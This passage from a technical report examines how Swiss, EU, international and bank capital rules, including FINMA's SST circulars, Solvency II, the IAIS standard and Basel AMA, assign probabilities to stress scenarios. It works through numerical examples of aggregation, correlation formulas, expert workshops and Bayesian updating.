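In Switzerland, parliament passes the insurance law, the government (the Federal Council) adds an ordinance, and FINMA, the supervisor, publishes circulars about how it applies both. As FINMA (2023) explained when it proposed new rules, a circular makes the supervisor's practice visible but can't create law.

FINMA's Circular 2008/44, *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2008), was the first of three circulars on the test and took effect in January 2009. The test itself has been in force since January 2011, according to FINMA's web page for insurers, also titled *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*.

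FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), or Circular 2017/3, replaced the earlier circular in January 2017 and has only five short paragraphs on scenarios. An insurer must include a scenario in target capital if its model does not sufficiently reflect that scenario. It can aggregate the scenario, adjust the model or add a surcharge.

The principle resembles the 2006 distinction between type 1 and type 2 scenarios, but the Federal Office of Private Insurance sorted those scenarios in advance for every insurer using the standard model. Under the 2017 circular, whether a scenario counts depends on the insurer's own model and risks, so a pandemic could count for one insurer but not for its competitor.

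Insurers also have to design their own scenarios, especially for risks their model covers badly. Under the 2017 circular, they were to consider the probabilities of extreme events and look for risk concentrations, where one event could greatly change their solvency. A concentration could be, for example, a large exposure to a single borrower or a legal or political risk. When insurers calculate a scenario loss, they have to assume they take no action after the event. FINMA can separately order stress tests, in which insurers also report how they would respond.

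The circular does not define when a model reflects a scenario "sufficiently", but it has a general rule on omissions. Together, the risks and details a model leaves out should not change the SST ratio by more than 10% or move the insurer across a threshold at which FINMA intervenes. The SST ratio is roughly available capital divided by expected shortfall, with an adjustment for the market value margin.

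Whether the example insurer can leave a scenario out under this rule depends on the scenario's probability. The insurer has CHF 300 million of capital and an expected shortfall of CHF 266.5 million, so its ratio is 113%, ignoring the margin. Adding a scenario with a loss of CHF 500 million and a weight of 0.5% lowers the ratio to 76%, a relative fall of about a third, so the insurer could not leave the scenario out. With a weight of 0.1%, expected shortfall would be about CHF 293 million and the ratio would be 102%, a relative fall of 9%. The insurer would still have enough capital, so it could leave the scenario out if the model omitted nothing else important.

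FINMA therefore needs at least a rough probability to decide whether a scenario matters, even if it then chooses a correction with no explicit weight. It also can't settle the question by checking the model's results against data. FINMA (2024) concedes in its explanations of the current rules that there is typically no simple way to verify numerically and beyond doubt whether the test's results reflect an insurer's risks.

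### What article 43 requires

Parliament amended the law in 2022, and the Federal Council (Bundesrat) revised the ordinance in June 2023. Both changes took effect in January 2024. The reform moved the test's main technical principles into the ordinance. For example, the amending text, the Bundesrat's *Verordnung über die Beaufsichtigung von privaten Versicherungsunternehmen* (2023), sets the worst 1% of outcomes as the basis for expected shortfall. Under the 2017 circular, FINMA could announce a different percentage a year in advance.

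Article 43 covers scenarios. In its current form, the Federal Council's *AVO* (2006), as the ordinance is known, sets out the following steps:

1. FINMA defines prescribed scenarios. These are events, or combinations of events, that one must expect with a certain probability in the next 12 months and that would harm certain insurers to a certain extent.
2. An insurer in an unusual position adapts the prescribed scenarios that this affects and gives its reasons.
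3. The insurer defines its own scenarios, taking account of its individual risks and how well its model covers them. It has to consider extreme events, especially those that affect several kinds of risk at once, and risk concentrations.
4. It calculates what each scenario would do to its capital by the end of the 12 months and uses the results in managing its risks.
5. If the model does not represent a scenario well enough, the scenario must count in target capital. FINMA decides how, in particular by aggregation, a change to the model or a surcharge.

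A prescribed scenario thus has a probability by definition, but article 43 does not state that probability, explain how to estimate it or require its publication. The law fixes the 1% tail but leaves the scenario weights to FINMA, although they can greatly affect the average loss in that tail. The article doesn't mention probability for an insurer's own scenarios.

Insurers must meet stricter standards when they use expert judgment themselves. FINMA's own ordinance on insurance supervision (FINMA, 2024) requires that competent people make these judgments and that a knowledgeable person can follow the reasoning. The insurer must also state roughly how much each judgment affects the result and how uncertain it is. These requirements would be sensible for scenario weights too, but neither article 43 nor the current circular applies them to the weights that FINMA chooses.

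### Three corrections with the same capital requirement

The three corrections can lead to the same amount of capital and still describe the insurer's risk very differently. Suppose the example insurer's model leaves out the CHF 500 million event and FINMA wants the insurer's expected shortfall to rise to CHF 395 million, the result of aggregation with a weight of 0.5%. FINMA could reach the same figure by making the insurer widen its bell curve, raising the standard deviation from CHF 100 million to CHF 148 million, though a real adjustment would probably be more selective. FINMA could also leave the model alone and add a surcharge of CHF 128 million.

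| Correction | Amount required | Modelled frequency of a loss above CHF 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation with a 0.5% weight | CHF 395 million | once in 160 years |
| Wider bell curve | CHF 395 million | once in 47 years |
| Surcharge | CHF 395 million | once in 740 years |

The insurer has CHF 300 million of capital, so the last column shows the modelled frequency of insolvency. The wider curve makes moderately bad years much more common, even though the model was missing only one rare event. The surcharge does not change the loss distribution, so the event still has zero probability in the model.

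The corrections also respond differently when the insurer reduces its risk. If it bought reinsurance that cut the scenario loss from CHF 500 million to CHF 300 million, aggregation would lower the requirement to about CHF 305 million, before the cost of the cover. That reduction gives the insurer a reason to deal with the risk that caused the problem. A surcharge fixed in francs would stay the same until FINMA reviewed it, and the wider curve would not change either.

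A surcharge has the practical advantage that nobody has to defend a probability, but someone has to choose the CHF 128 million. If FINMA derives that amount from an assumed frequency, the surcharge still depends on a probability, which outsiders can't see. Otherwise, it is hard to say why CHF 128 million is better than CHF 50 million or CHF 300 million.

### The rules that FINMA drafted and then left out

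In August 2023, FINMA opened a three-month consultation on a much shorter circular. The draft, FINMA's *Schweizer Solvenztest (SST)*, contained four rules on counting scenarios in target capital:

- An insurer that used only standard models, without any adjustment that needed approval, did not have to count scenarios. FINMA could still order it to count particular ones because of its specific risks.
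- For an insurer with an internal model of market risk, FINMA would decide case by case whether the insurer had to aggregate any of the relevant prescribed scenarios, which ones, and with what probability. The decision would depend on how well the model covered those scenarios.
- FINMA could approve a different method of aggregation as part of an internal model.
- An insurer's own scenarios would generally not count if they increased its capital.

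The first rule reverses the position in 2006, when users of the standard model were the main group that had to aggregate. FINMA's report on the draft described the four rules as matching the content of its existing guidance on scenarios, so the exemption must have begun before August 2023.

The second rule could reduce the double counting that came from giving every insurer the same weights for market crises, because a supervisor that examines each model separately can assign just the probability missing from that model.

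FINMA did not explain why the draft singled out market risk. One plausible reason is that an insurer building its own model can gain by making crashes look rare, and a common set of market scenarios lets FINMA compare such models.

The final version, FINMA's *Schweizer Solvenztest (SST)* (2024) (Circular 2024/1), took effect on 1 September 2024 without any of these four rules. Its opening paragraph still lists scenarios among its subjects, but the section on them is gone, which suggests that FINMA removed it late. In 2023, FINMA planned to withdraw the older guidance because the circular would take over its content. It withdrew the guidance anyway, and stated in June 2024 that current solvency practice would not change.

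Scenarios now appear in two places in the circular. Each year, FINMA publishes its requirements, including the prescribed scenarios, six months before insurers submit their reports. For a 30 April deadline, as in the 2017 circular, that means the end of October. FINMA also notifies an insurer individually, six months ahead where possible, if the insurer has to aggregate scenarios, adjust its model or accept a surcharge. The corresponding paragraph in the 2017 circular mentioned adjustments and surcharges but not aggregation.

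The circular therefore does not settle whether users of unadjusted standard models are exempt in the 2026 and 2027 tests. The exemption probably continues, because FINMA said its practice would not change. An exemption also fits article 45 of the ordinance, in which the Federal Council requires standard models to represent the risks of most insurers adequately. If a standard model does not fit a particular insurer, FINMA may order changes to it, the use of another model or the inclusion of scenarios in target capital. But article 43 contains no general exemption for standard models, so the details depend on FINMA's yearly requirements and its notices to individual insurers.

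A weight set for a single insurer can be a better estimate of what that insurer's model lacks, but it is harder for outsiders to question. Anyone could read the 2006 table and ask why terrorism had a weight of 0.5%. The circular does not require FINMA to publish a weight it assigns to a single insurer, so other insurers may never learn of it.

### Why FINMA narrowed aggregation

FINMA gave no reason for the narrowing in the chapters on the circular that it published with the 2023 draft and the final version. Possible reasons include known problems with the original method, such as double counting and the seemingly excessive effect on capital in the 2005 trial. FINMA also reviews its standard models regularly, and an event already built into the model that most insurers use does not need to be added again.

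How much this lowered required capital depends on how much more severe the standard models had become in the meantime. In the 2005 trial, scenarios raised expected shortfall by 5% to 50%. Removing scenarios with that effect would reduce it by about 5% to 33% if nothing else changed. If FINMA had made the models more severe by the same amount, the requirement would be unchanged, and the judgments about rare events would now be in the models' parameters instead of in a table of weights.

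Case-by-case decisions are feasible partly because the Swiss market is small. FINMA's *SST survey 2024* (2024) covers 131 insurers, of which only 44 are in supervisory categories 2 and 3, the two it uses for larger insurers. Most of the others are small general insurers or captives, reinsurers that belong to the companies whose risks they cover.

Scenarios remain part of the test even where they don't affect target capital, because article 43 requires every insurer to calculate the resulting losses and use them in managing its risks. FINMA's ordinance also lists scenario analysis among the tools for validating internal models. Its explanations describe a reverse version, in which the insurer identifies the events that drive target capital in the model and compares them with those experts would have expected to matter most. If pandemics are missing, for example, that may indicate a problem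 with the model, and the insurer can notice this without first agreeing on how often pandemics occur.

Under FINMA's *Small insurers regime and relief for insurers*, some small insurers may leave out detailed information on the impact of scenarios for up to three years in a row, as long as their risks remain sufficiently transparent. To qualify, a small primary insurer (one that sells policies directly, unlike a reinsurer) needs, among other things, an average SST ratio of at least 250% over three years. The exact weight of a scenario will rarely decide whether an insurer with that much spare capital passes the test. But a high ratio is weaker evidence of safety if the model omits an important event, and a large scenario loss is one way FINMA could discover the omission.

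## How do other insurance rules and insurers' own models put a likelihood on a scenario?

The Swiss table of 2006 gave each scenario its own probability. For the European Union's Solvency II rules, regulators set a single probability, one year in 200, for all prescribed events and then chose how severe each event should be. An insurer with an internal model usually starts by asking its own experts how often an event happens and how much it would cost.

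### One fire in the European standard formula

An insurer without an internal model uses Solvency II's standard formula, which calculates a separate capital charge for each type of risk and then combines the charges. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014) so that insurers could judge whether the formula suits their business. According to the paper, each charge should equal the 99.5% value at risk over one year, and so should the total.

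Fire is one of six man-made catastrophes in the formula, along with motor liability, marine, aviation, general liability and credit insurance. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), as first adopted, an insurer finds the circle with a radius of 200 metres that contains the most valuable group of buildings it covers against fire or explosion, including terrorist explosions. A building counts even if only part of it lies inside the circle. The insurer then assumes it must immediately pay the full sum insured on all these buildings.

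Suppose the buildings in the circle have a total sum insured of €400 million, and a reinsurer pays the part of any loss between €50 million and €350 million. The insurer keeps the first €50 million and the last €50 million, so its charge for fire is €100 million.

It combines this with its other charges, Cᵢ, using a correlation ρᵢⱼ for each pair of risks:

C = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ Cᵢ Cⱼ)

The formula treats the man-made catastrophes as independent, so it combines their charges by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the insurer also has charges of €30 million for motor liability and €40 million for general liability, the three together come to √(100² + 30² + 40²), or €112 million. Adding an independent charge of €150 million for natural catastrophes gives €187 million. The insurer then combines this with its charge for ordinary underwriting risk, say €250 million, at a correlation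 of 25%, which gives €348 million. Without the fire charge, the total would be €328 million.

A fire that destroys €400 million worth of buildings therefore adds about €20 million to required capital, and combining the result with market risk would reduce that addition further. The effect grows quickly for an insurer that depends heavily on one district. If the loss after reinsurance were €200 million instead of €100 million, the fire would add about €72 million.

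EIOPA concedes that this way of combining charges can make the total too high or too low. It works for normal distributions, but insurance losses are usually skewed, and different kinds of extreme loss can happen together more often than a correlation suggests. For two risks X and Y with an average loss of zero, EIOPA therefore chooses ρ to bring VaR(X)² + VaR(Y)² + 2ρ VaR(X) VaR(Y) as close as possible to the square of the true combined value at risk. The correlations therefore partly correct for the formula's errors. For risks that regulators intend to be independent, EIOPA accepts a low positive correlation as a precaution.

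The example insurer from the Swiss calculation shows how large the error can be. Its 99.5% value at risk was CHF 257.6 million without scenarios. Combining this with an independent charge of CHF 500 million with the square-root formula gives CHF 562 million. Suppose the charge represents a single event that costs CHF 500 million once in 200 years and nothing otherwise. Mixing that event into the loss distribution, as the Swiss do, gives a 99.5% value at risk of only CHF 344 million. The mixture would reach CHF 562 million only if the event happened about once in 53 years.

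The European formula is cautious in this case because the square root treats the CHF 500 million as one point on a bell curve of possible losses. That is more reasonable for fire than for a single all-or-nothing event, since an insurer can suffer fires of any size. The 1-in-200 label is also easy to defend only if the circle stands for all the ways an insurer could suffer a fire loss of that size. If the label instead meant that each insurer's most valuable circle had a 0.5% chance of burning down each year, and 20 insurers had theirs in 20 different places, Europe would lose one of them about every ten years.

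### How a probability becomes a constant

The 200-metre radius seems to be a compromise. CEIOPS, the committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA, set up a task force with reinsurers, brokers, a catastrophe modelling firm and Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. CEIOPS's *Catastrophe Task Force Report on Standardised Scenarios for the Catastrophe Risk Module* (2010) sets out two separate scenarios. In the fire scenario, everything within 150 metres is a total loss, with an industrial site as the example. In the terrorism scenario, half the insured value within 300 metres is lost. The final regulation covers both causes in a single fire scenario.

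It is hard to work back from a radius to a probability. The task force's motor liability scenario is more useful for this, because CEIOPS listed every assumption. Somewhere in Europe, an accident leads to claims of €275 million once in 20 years, and Europe has 300 million insured vehicles. The yearly frequency per vehicle is

λ = −ln(1 − 1/20) / 300,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

For larger losses, the task force used a Pareto curve with a shape parameter of 2, on which an accident that costs twice as much is four times as rare. An insurer with N vehicles and no limit on its payments therefore suffers losses above x, in millions of euros, with a yearly frequency of λN(275/x)². Setting this equal to −ln(0.995), the frequency that corresponds to one year in 200, and solving for x gives

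x ≈ €50,800 × √N

An insurer with 3 million vehicles would have a charge of €88 million. In the regulation, the European Commission rounded the constant to €50,000 and made adjustments for small insurers and for policies with payment limits. The regulation gives the €50,000 but not the judgment behind it that such an accident happens once in 20 years. If the task force had chosen once in 10 years, the constant would have been about €72,800, or 43% higher.

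The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) raises the constant to €67,500 for a different reason: prices have risen by nearly 35% since 2014. It keeps the fire scenario, adding only a paragraph on how to identify the circle in a side calculation for reinsurance. *Solvency II Delegated Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, gives 30 January 2027 as the expected starting date.

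EIOPA advises the Commission on such parameters. Before an earlier review, the Commission asked for advice on man-made catastrophes, among other subjects, according to EIOPA's *Second set of Advice on SII DR Review*. New data on terrorist bombs in financial districts are harder to get than new data on natural catastrophes, which scientists and modelling firms keep producing. For natural catastrophes, EIOPA's *Opinion on the 2023/2024 Reassessment exercise of the nat cat standard formula* (2025) refers to recalibration every three to five years.

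EIOPA explains that the standard formula does not explicitly include a risk, and so has no shock for it, when data are too scarce for a reliable calibration that represents the whole market. Insurers still have to consider whether such a risk matters to them. Swiss practice in 2006 was nearly the opposite, because a gap in the statistical model was the reason for adding a scenario with a rough weight. The European approach avoids a number that nobody can defend, but it leaves the formula with no explicit capital charge for the risk.

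### A bomb and a pandemic in the Insurance Capital Standard

On 5 December 2024, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS (2024)) adopted the Insurance Capital Standard, its first comprehensive global capital standard. It applies to insurance groups that operate internationally. These groups may run simulation models for natural catastrophes, and they evaluate three scenarios for man-made ones: a terrorist attack, a pandemic and losses on credit insurance.

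In the terrorist attack scenario, a five-tonne bomb explodes at the group's largest concentration of insured buildings. Under IAIS's *ICS Level 1 and Level 2 texts* (2024), the blast destroys 100% of insured value within 200 metres, 25% between 200 and 400 metres, and 10% between 400 and 500 metres. It also kills 15% of the insured people within 200 metres and 1.5% of those between 200 and 500 metres. The group finds its largest concentration separately for property and for people and adds the two losses, so the total can combine property damage from a bomb in London with deaths from another in New York.

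One can compare the blast with the European scenarios by assuming that insured value is spread evenly over the ground. Property loss is then proportional to the area times the share destroyed. That product is π × (200² + 0.25 × (400² − 200²) + 0.1 × (500² − 400²)), or 79,000π square metres, for the new bomb and 40,000π square metres for the European fire.

| Scenario | Share of insured value destroyed | Loss relative to the European fire |
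|---|---|---|
| Fire, 2010 proposal | 100% within 150 m | 56% |
| Terrorism, 2010 proposal | 50% within 300 m | 113% |
| European fire, including terrorism | 100% within 200 m | 100% |
| Insurance Capital Standard, terrorism | 100%, 25% and 10% in three zones out to 500 m | 198% |

Real business districts are densest in the middle, so the actual differences are probably smaller. But the regulators meant each of these scenarios to correspond to a one-in-200-year loss, and the largest is still three and a half times the smallest.

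For pandemics, the international standard is milder than the EU rule. The IAIS scenario adds 1 death per 1,000 insured people, while the European Commission's scenario for life catastrophes raises the yearly death rate by 0.15 percentage points, or 1.5 deaths per 1,000. A life insurer that would lose €20 billion if all its customers died would have a capital charge of €20 million under the IAIS standard and €30 million under the EU rule.

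The Swiss pandemic scenario of 2006 was much deadlier than the European and international shocks, at 5.8 deaths per 1,000 people. Part of this gap is reasonable because insured people tend to be younger and healthier than the general population. But the Swiss supervisor gave its pandemic a weight of 1%, twice the probability that the European and international rules attached to their milder shocks. At least some of these supervisors must have been far from the true frequency, and the three rules don't show which.

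The IAIS also excludes the effects of catastrophes on financial markets, because market and credit risks have their own charges. This prevents double counting, but a fall in share prices during a pandemic is then reflected only through any correlation applied between the charges.

IAIS's *ICS calibration document* (2024) traces the man-made scenarios to the Realistic Disaster Scenarios of Lloyd's. IAIS meant them to support a 99.5% value at risk for each individual group, and it says the work involved "a high degree of expert judgement" and some simplification. For ordinary non-life claims, in contrast, IAIS fitted lognormal curves to insurers' claims histories, with at least eight years of data from each of three or more insurers, but it also used judgment to add something for liabilities that emerge slowly.

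A trial in 2015 helped IAIS decide which scenarios to keep. Natural catastrophes made up 40.3% of the losses that groups reported, a liability catastrophe 31.0%, a pandemic 14.8%, terrorism 5.6%, and credit and surety 5.4%. IAIS dropped collisions of ships and of aircraft, at 1.6% and 1.3%, because they were too small to matter. The liability catastrophe, the second largest, is also missing from the final list. Under the standard, a catastrophe without its own charge belongs to the ordinary risk on new premiums, so the likelihood of a liability catastrophe is now part of a factor that also covers everyday claims.

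The square root reduces the terrorism scenario's effect on the catastrophe charge. For a group whose losses have the proportions from the trial, excluding the scenarios that IAIS removed, the charge is √(40.3² + 14.8² + 5.6² + 5.4²), or 43.6. Doubling the terrorism loss raises it by 2.4%, to 44.7. For an average group, it therefore makes little difference whether the scenario assumes a two-tonne or a five-tonne bomb. The scenario's accuracy matters mainly for the groups it is meant to catch, which have a large share of their business in one place.

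In Intelligent Insurer's *Terrorism managing and mitigating an evolving threat*, the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo argues that insurers should weigh the possible outcomes around a target instead of drawing a circle and assuming that one bomb goes off there. This would bring insurers closer to a real loss distribution, but they would need a probability for each outcome. CEIOPS also recommended that insurers consider a partial internal model before relying on its standard scenarios.

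### Workshops and fitted curves

An insurer's internal model can replace all or part of the standard formula. The insurer can fit the model to data on car accidents or windstorms, but it has far fewer observations of a cyberattack that stops its payments for a month, a large fraud, or a court ruling that it sold thousands of customers the wrong product. Insurers group many of these events under operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events.

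Firms usually estimate a scenario's likelihood in a workshop. The organisers collect past incidents, near misses and known weaknesses, and write a short account of how the event might unfold. They invite people who know the systems, contracts and costs, and ask them how often they expect the event to happen and how large the loss would be. An actuary fits a curve to the answers, and the firm simulates losses from that curve together with its other risks.

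The questions can take two forms. The experts may give the frequency of the event and, separately, the range of losses if it happens. Suppose they think that a serious system failure happens once in 20 years, that half of such failures would cost more than CHF 10 million, and that one in ten would cost more than CHF 60 million. A failure costing more than CHF 60 million then happens in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of years, so CHF 60 million is the 1-in-200 loss. (This ignores the small chance of two failures in one year.)

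Alternatively, the experts state yearly losses directly. Suppose they agree that the firm would lose more than CHF 5 million in one year out of 10, and more than CHF 40 million in one year out of 100. The actuary assumes a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. On the standard bell curve, the 90% point is 1.282 and the 99% point is 2.326, so the two answers give two equations, with losses in millions:

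ln 5 = μ + 1.282σ

ln 40 = μ + 2.326σ

Subtracting one from the other gives σ = ln 8 / 1.045 = 1.99, so μ = −0.94. The 99.5% point of the standard normal distribution is 2.576, so the 1-in-200 loss is exp(−0.94 + 2.576 × 1.99), or about CHF 66 million.

Suppose one expert objects that a CHF 40 million loss is more like a 1-in-50-year event, and the others give way. The 98% point, 2.054, replaces 2.326 in the second equation. The standard deviation σ rises to 2.69, μ falls to −1.84, and the 1-in-200 loss becomes about CHF 163 million. The charge is two and a half times as large, even though the experts still estimate the event's loss at CHF 40 million.

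The change is so large because the firm asks about 1 year in 10 and 1 year in 100 and then extrapolates to 1 in 200. A different 1-in-100 answer changes the slope of the line the actuary extrapolates. Here it also lowers the median yearly loss, from about CHF 390,000 to CHF 160,000, although the experts meant to report a higher risk. When the firm asks about frequency and size separately, doubling the frequency changes the result less. If the system failure above happened once in 10 years instead of once in 20, a lognormal curve through the same loss estimates would give a 1-in-200 loss of about CHF 100 million, up from CHF 60 million.

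The actuary's choice of curve also matters, because a Pareto curve, like the one in the European motor scenario, can pass through the same two points.

| The experts' label for CHF 40 million | 1-in-200 loss, lognormal | 1-in-200 loss, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | CHF 66 million | CHF 75 million |
| Once in 50 years | CHF 163 million | CHF 240 million |

Both curves fit the experts' answers perfectly, so those answers can't be used to tell which curve is right. Here the label affects the result more than the choice of curve does. The uncertainty is greater for expected shortfall, the Swiss measure. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is about CHF 104 million for the first lognormal curve and CHF 383 million for the second. The Pareto curve in the bottom row has a tail so heavy that the average is infinite, so an actuary would also have to judge where to cap the losses.

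Combining the risks reduces the effect, as it did for the fire. If the example insurer, with its 99.5% value at risk of CHF 257.6 million, adds this operational risk and treats it as independent, its total rises to about CHF 266 million with the first lognormal curve and roughly CHF 290 million with the second. The two curves differ by almost CHF 100 million for the operational risk alone, but the totals differ by only about a quarter of that. The difference between the totals would be larger if the firm assumed that large operational losses tend to happen in years that are already bad.

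### Checking the experts' answers

Martin Neil and Neil Cantle have proposed using Bayes' theorem to combine such judgments with data, in an article that the actuarial firm Milliman summarises. They note that there will never be enough data for the rare scenarios of interest, and perhaps none. A simple version treats the experts' "once in 100 years" as if they had watched the firm for 100 years and seen one event. After 20 real years without an event, the estimate barely changes, to one in 120 years, or 0.83%. If ten similar firms instead pool 20 years of data each and find four events, the estimate becomes five in 300 years, or once in 60, and the firm is then much closer to the CHF 163 million than to the CHF 66 million.

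Sharing data can therefore help a lot, provided the firms are similar. But someone has to decide that the experts' opinion is worth 100 years of observation. If it were counted as 1,000 years with ten events instead, the same pooled data would give an estimate of about once in 86 years.

Supervisors mostly regulate how a firm reaches its numbers. For the natural catastrophe models that groups may use under the international standard, IAIS requires rigorous validation, tests of data and expert judgment, approval by senior management and evidence that the group uses the model in its decisions. The group must also document the model's weaknesses, list the natural catastrophes it has not modelled and explain why it left them out. The European Commission has added a requirement that firms have procedures to avoid relying too much on past data about climate trends, since an internal model may otherwise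 underestimate the risk.

A supervisor can use rules of this kind to identify a workshop that keeps no record or a curve that nobody can explain, but not to determine whether CHF 40 million is a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-100 loss. Rerunning the model with the other probability is still worthwhile, because it shows how much the result depends on that probability. An approved figure of CHF 66 million looks much less solid next to the CHF 163 million.

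### Who chooses the number

| Method | Who chooses | Form of the likelihood | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss table of 2006 | The supervisor | A weight for each scenario | The story and the weight |
| European standard formula | The legislator, on the advice of its insurance authority | A shock with a 1-in-200 label | The shock |
| Insurance Capital Standard | Supervisors from many countries jointly | A shock with a 1-in-200 label | The shock and a short account of its origin |
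| Internal model | The firm, with the supervisor's approval | Workshop answers and a fitted curve | Usually very little |

When legislators set the shock, every insurer faces the same one and none can negotiate it down, but it is slow to change and fits no firm exactly. Agreement among several rules may be weak evidence, because regulators borrow from one another. In the chapter *Operational risk* of its calibration document, the IAIS says it based the operational risk charge essentially on existing frameworks, Solvency II in particular, and adjusted it by expert judgment.

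The main argument for letting a firm's experts choose the likelihood is that they know its systems and contracts far better than a legislator does. But the firm also has to provide the capital, so it benefits from choosing a lower likelihood. In the lognormal example, assigning the same loss a return period of 100 years instead of 50 reduces the capital needed for that risk by CHF 97 million. The supervisor reviewing the model has hardly more past events to judge that choice by than the experts in the workshop did.

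## What happened when banks chose the weights themselves?

Banks have used their own experts' probabilities on a much larger scale than insurers. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach in the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank with its supervisor's approval could calculate its own capital for operational risk, using workshops much like those that insurers run. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the common rules, proposed abolishing this approach. Banks also choose scenario weights under IFRS 9, an accounting standard for loan losses that is still in force.

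### Four kinds of information and one number

Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000. Most banks had only a few years of loss records, so the rules required them to use four kinds of information: their own losses, losses at other banks, scenario analysis, and indicators of the state of the business, such as staff turnover and audit findings. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) explains that the rules deliberately left banks a lot of freedom in combining the four.

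The usual model combined the number of losses in a year, N, with the size of each loss, X. The yearly loss is the sum X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. Nearly every bank used a Poisson distribution for N, which needs only the average number of losses a year. Banks chose among many distributions for X.

Banks used workshops to assign each scenario a frequency and a loss amount. *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital* (Dutta and Babbel, 2010) gives the example of a bank that reads about a $50 million fraud at a competitor, reviews its own controls, and estimates that a similar fraud would cost it $20 million and happen once in ten years.

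Suppose the bank has five years of loss records. If it adds the $20 million as another loss, it treats the fraud as happening once in five years instead of once in ten. According to Dutta and Babbel, mistakes of this kind typically produced absurd results, such as required capital of 1,000 times the value of the firm. Other banks calculated one capital figure from their loss records and another from their scenarios, then picked a number in between.

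### Updating an expert's frequency

Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, proposed a more principled way to combine the two. The expert gives a best estimate of the yearly frequency and some indication of how uncertain it is. The bank turns this into a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is αβ. If the bank then observes k events in n years, Bayes' theorem gives a new estimate:

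frequency = (α + k) / (1/β + n)

As in the Bayesian calculation for insurers, the expert's opinion counts as past observation, here α events in 1/β years.

Suppose one expert thinks a large fraud happens once in 20 years, and the bank gives this opinion the same weight as 20 years of data (α = 1, 1/β = 20). Another expert thinks it happens once in 100 years, and the bank gives that opinion the same weight as 100 years of data.

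| What the bank observes | "Once in 20 years" becomes | "Once in 100 years" becomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |
| 5 years, no fraud | 4% | 0.95% | 4.2 |
| 5 years, one fraud | 8% | 1.9% | 4.2 |
| 20 years, no fraud | 2.5% | 0.83% | 3.0 |
| 60 years, no fraud | 1.25% | 0.63% | 2.0 |

Five years without a fraud do little to settle the disagreement. The first expert would give such a run a probability of 80%, and the second would give it 95%. A manager who began with equal confidence in both would therefore favour the second expert's estimate of "once in 100 years" by only 54 to 46. The two estimates would come within a factor of two only after 60 years without a fraud.

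To estimate the effect on capital, suppose a fraud costs at least €10 million and losses follow a Pareto curve on which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls to a quarter when that loss doubles. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is then roughly €10 million × √(annual frequency of fraud / 0.001). The experts' figures for this loss are €71 million and €32 million before the five years and €63 million and €31 million afterwards, so the gap shrinks from €39 million to €32 million.

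If the bank instead counted each opinion as 20 years of data, five years without a fraud would lower both estimates by a fifth, to 4% and 0.8%, and one would still be five times the other.

In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's own example, the data are more useful because the event is common. An expert expects 0.5 losses a year and is two-thirds sure that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The estimate falls to 0.436 after one year without a loss and to 0.385 after two. They then simulate 15 years of losses with a true rate of 0.6, and the estimate gets close to 0.6 after about 12 years. At that rate, a bank would expect 7.2 losses in 12 years, whereas it would take 720 years to expect as many losses of a kind that happens once in 100 years.

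The method is still better than relying on a short record alone. Shevchenko and Wüthrich imagine a bank that began collecting data two years ago and has already suffered a loss whose true frequency is once in 100 years. The record alone would give an estimate of once in two years. Combining it with the expert's estimate of once in 100 years gives two events in 102 years, or about 2% a year, which is too high but much closer to the true rate.

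They also let experts revise the estimate when the bank changes its controls, since past losses don't reflect the new controls. That is reasonable, but it gives the bank another chance to replace an inconvenient number with a judgment.

Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, extended the method to include losses at other banks. In this version, the industry's experience supplies the starting distribution, which is updated with the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) points out that the formula assumes the experts form their opinions independently of the bank's losses.

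In practice, banks rarely kept their scenario estimates independent of their own loss data. Of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's survey of practice, 38 used their internal losses as an input to scenario analysis. This can count the same loss twice. For example, if industry data suggest one fraud in 50 years and the bank has had one in the past ten, combining the two gives two frauds in 60 years, or 3.3% a year. If an expert who remembers that fraud then says "once in ten years", and the bank treats this as ten more years of evidence, the estimate rises to three in 70, or 4.3%. The Swiss test had the same problem, but here the double counting comes from the expert's memory and is harder to spot.

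### Reweighting the loss history

Dutta and Babbel start from the curve that the bank has fitted to its own loss sizes, and change it until large losses are as frequent as the scenarios imply. For the $20 million fraud, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The scenario happens once in ten years, so the bank simulates ten years' worth of losses from its existing model. A bank with 20 losses a year needs about 200, and one with 50 a year needs about 500.
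2. It counts how many of these losses fall in the scenario's range, say $15 million to $25 million.
3. If there are none, it draws one from that part of the curve and adds it to the sample.
4. It fits the same type of curve to the enlarged sample and calculates required capital.
5. It repeats all this at least 10,000 times and takes the median capital figure.

The first step corrects the earlier mistake because the fraud now appears once in ten years of losses instead of once in five. It also explains why the same scenario matters more to a bank with few losses, since one loss among 200 changes the curve more than one among 500.

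The procedure never lowers the probability of a large loss. If the bank's experts consider an event rarer than the loss record suggests, the procedure keeps the probability from the record. This gives some protection against optimistic estimates from workshops, although a bank can still leave out a scenario or give it too low a frequency to have any effect.

Dutta and Babbel measure the effect of a scenario by dividing the probability of its loss range after the adjustment by the probability before. They applied this to 16 scenarios from a large financial institution, using five curves for the institution's loss sizes. Two standard statistical tests rejected none of the five. The table gives the results for the most severe scenario, whose losses were at least 3,500 times the mildest scenario's lower limit.

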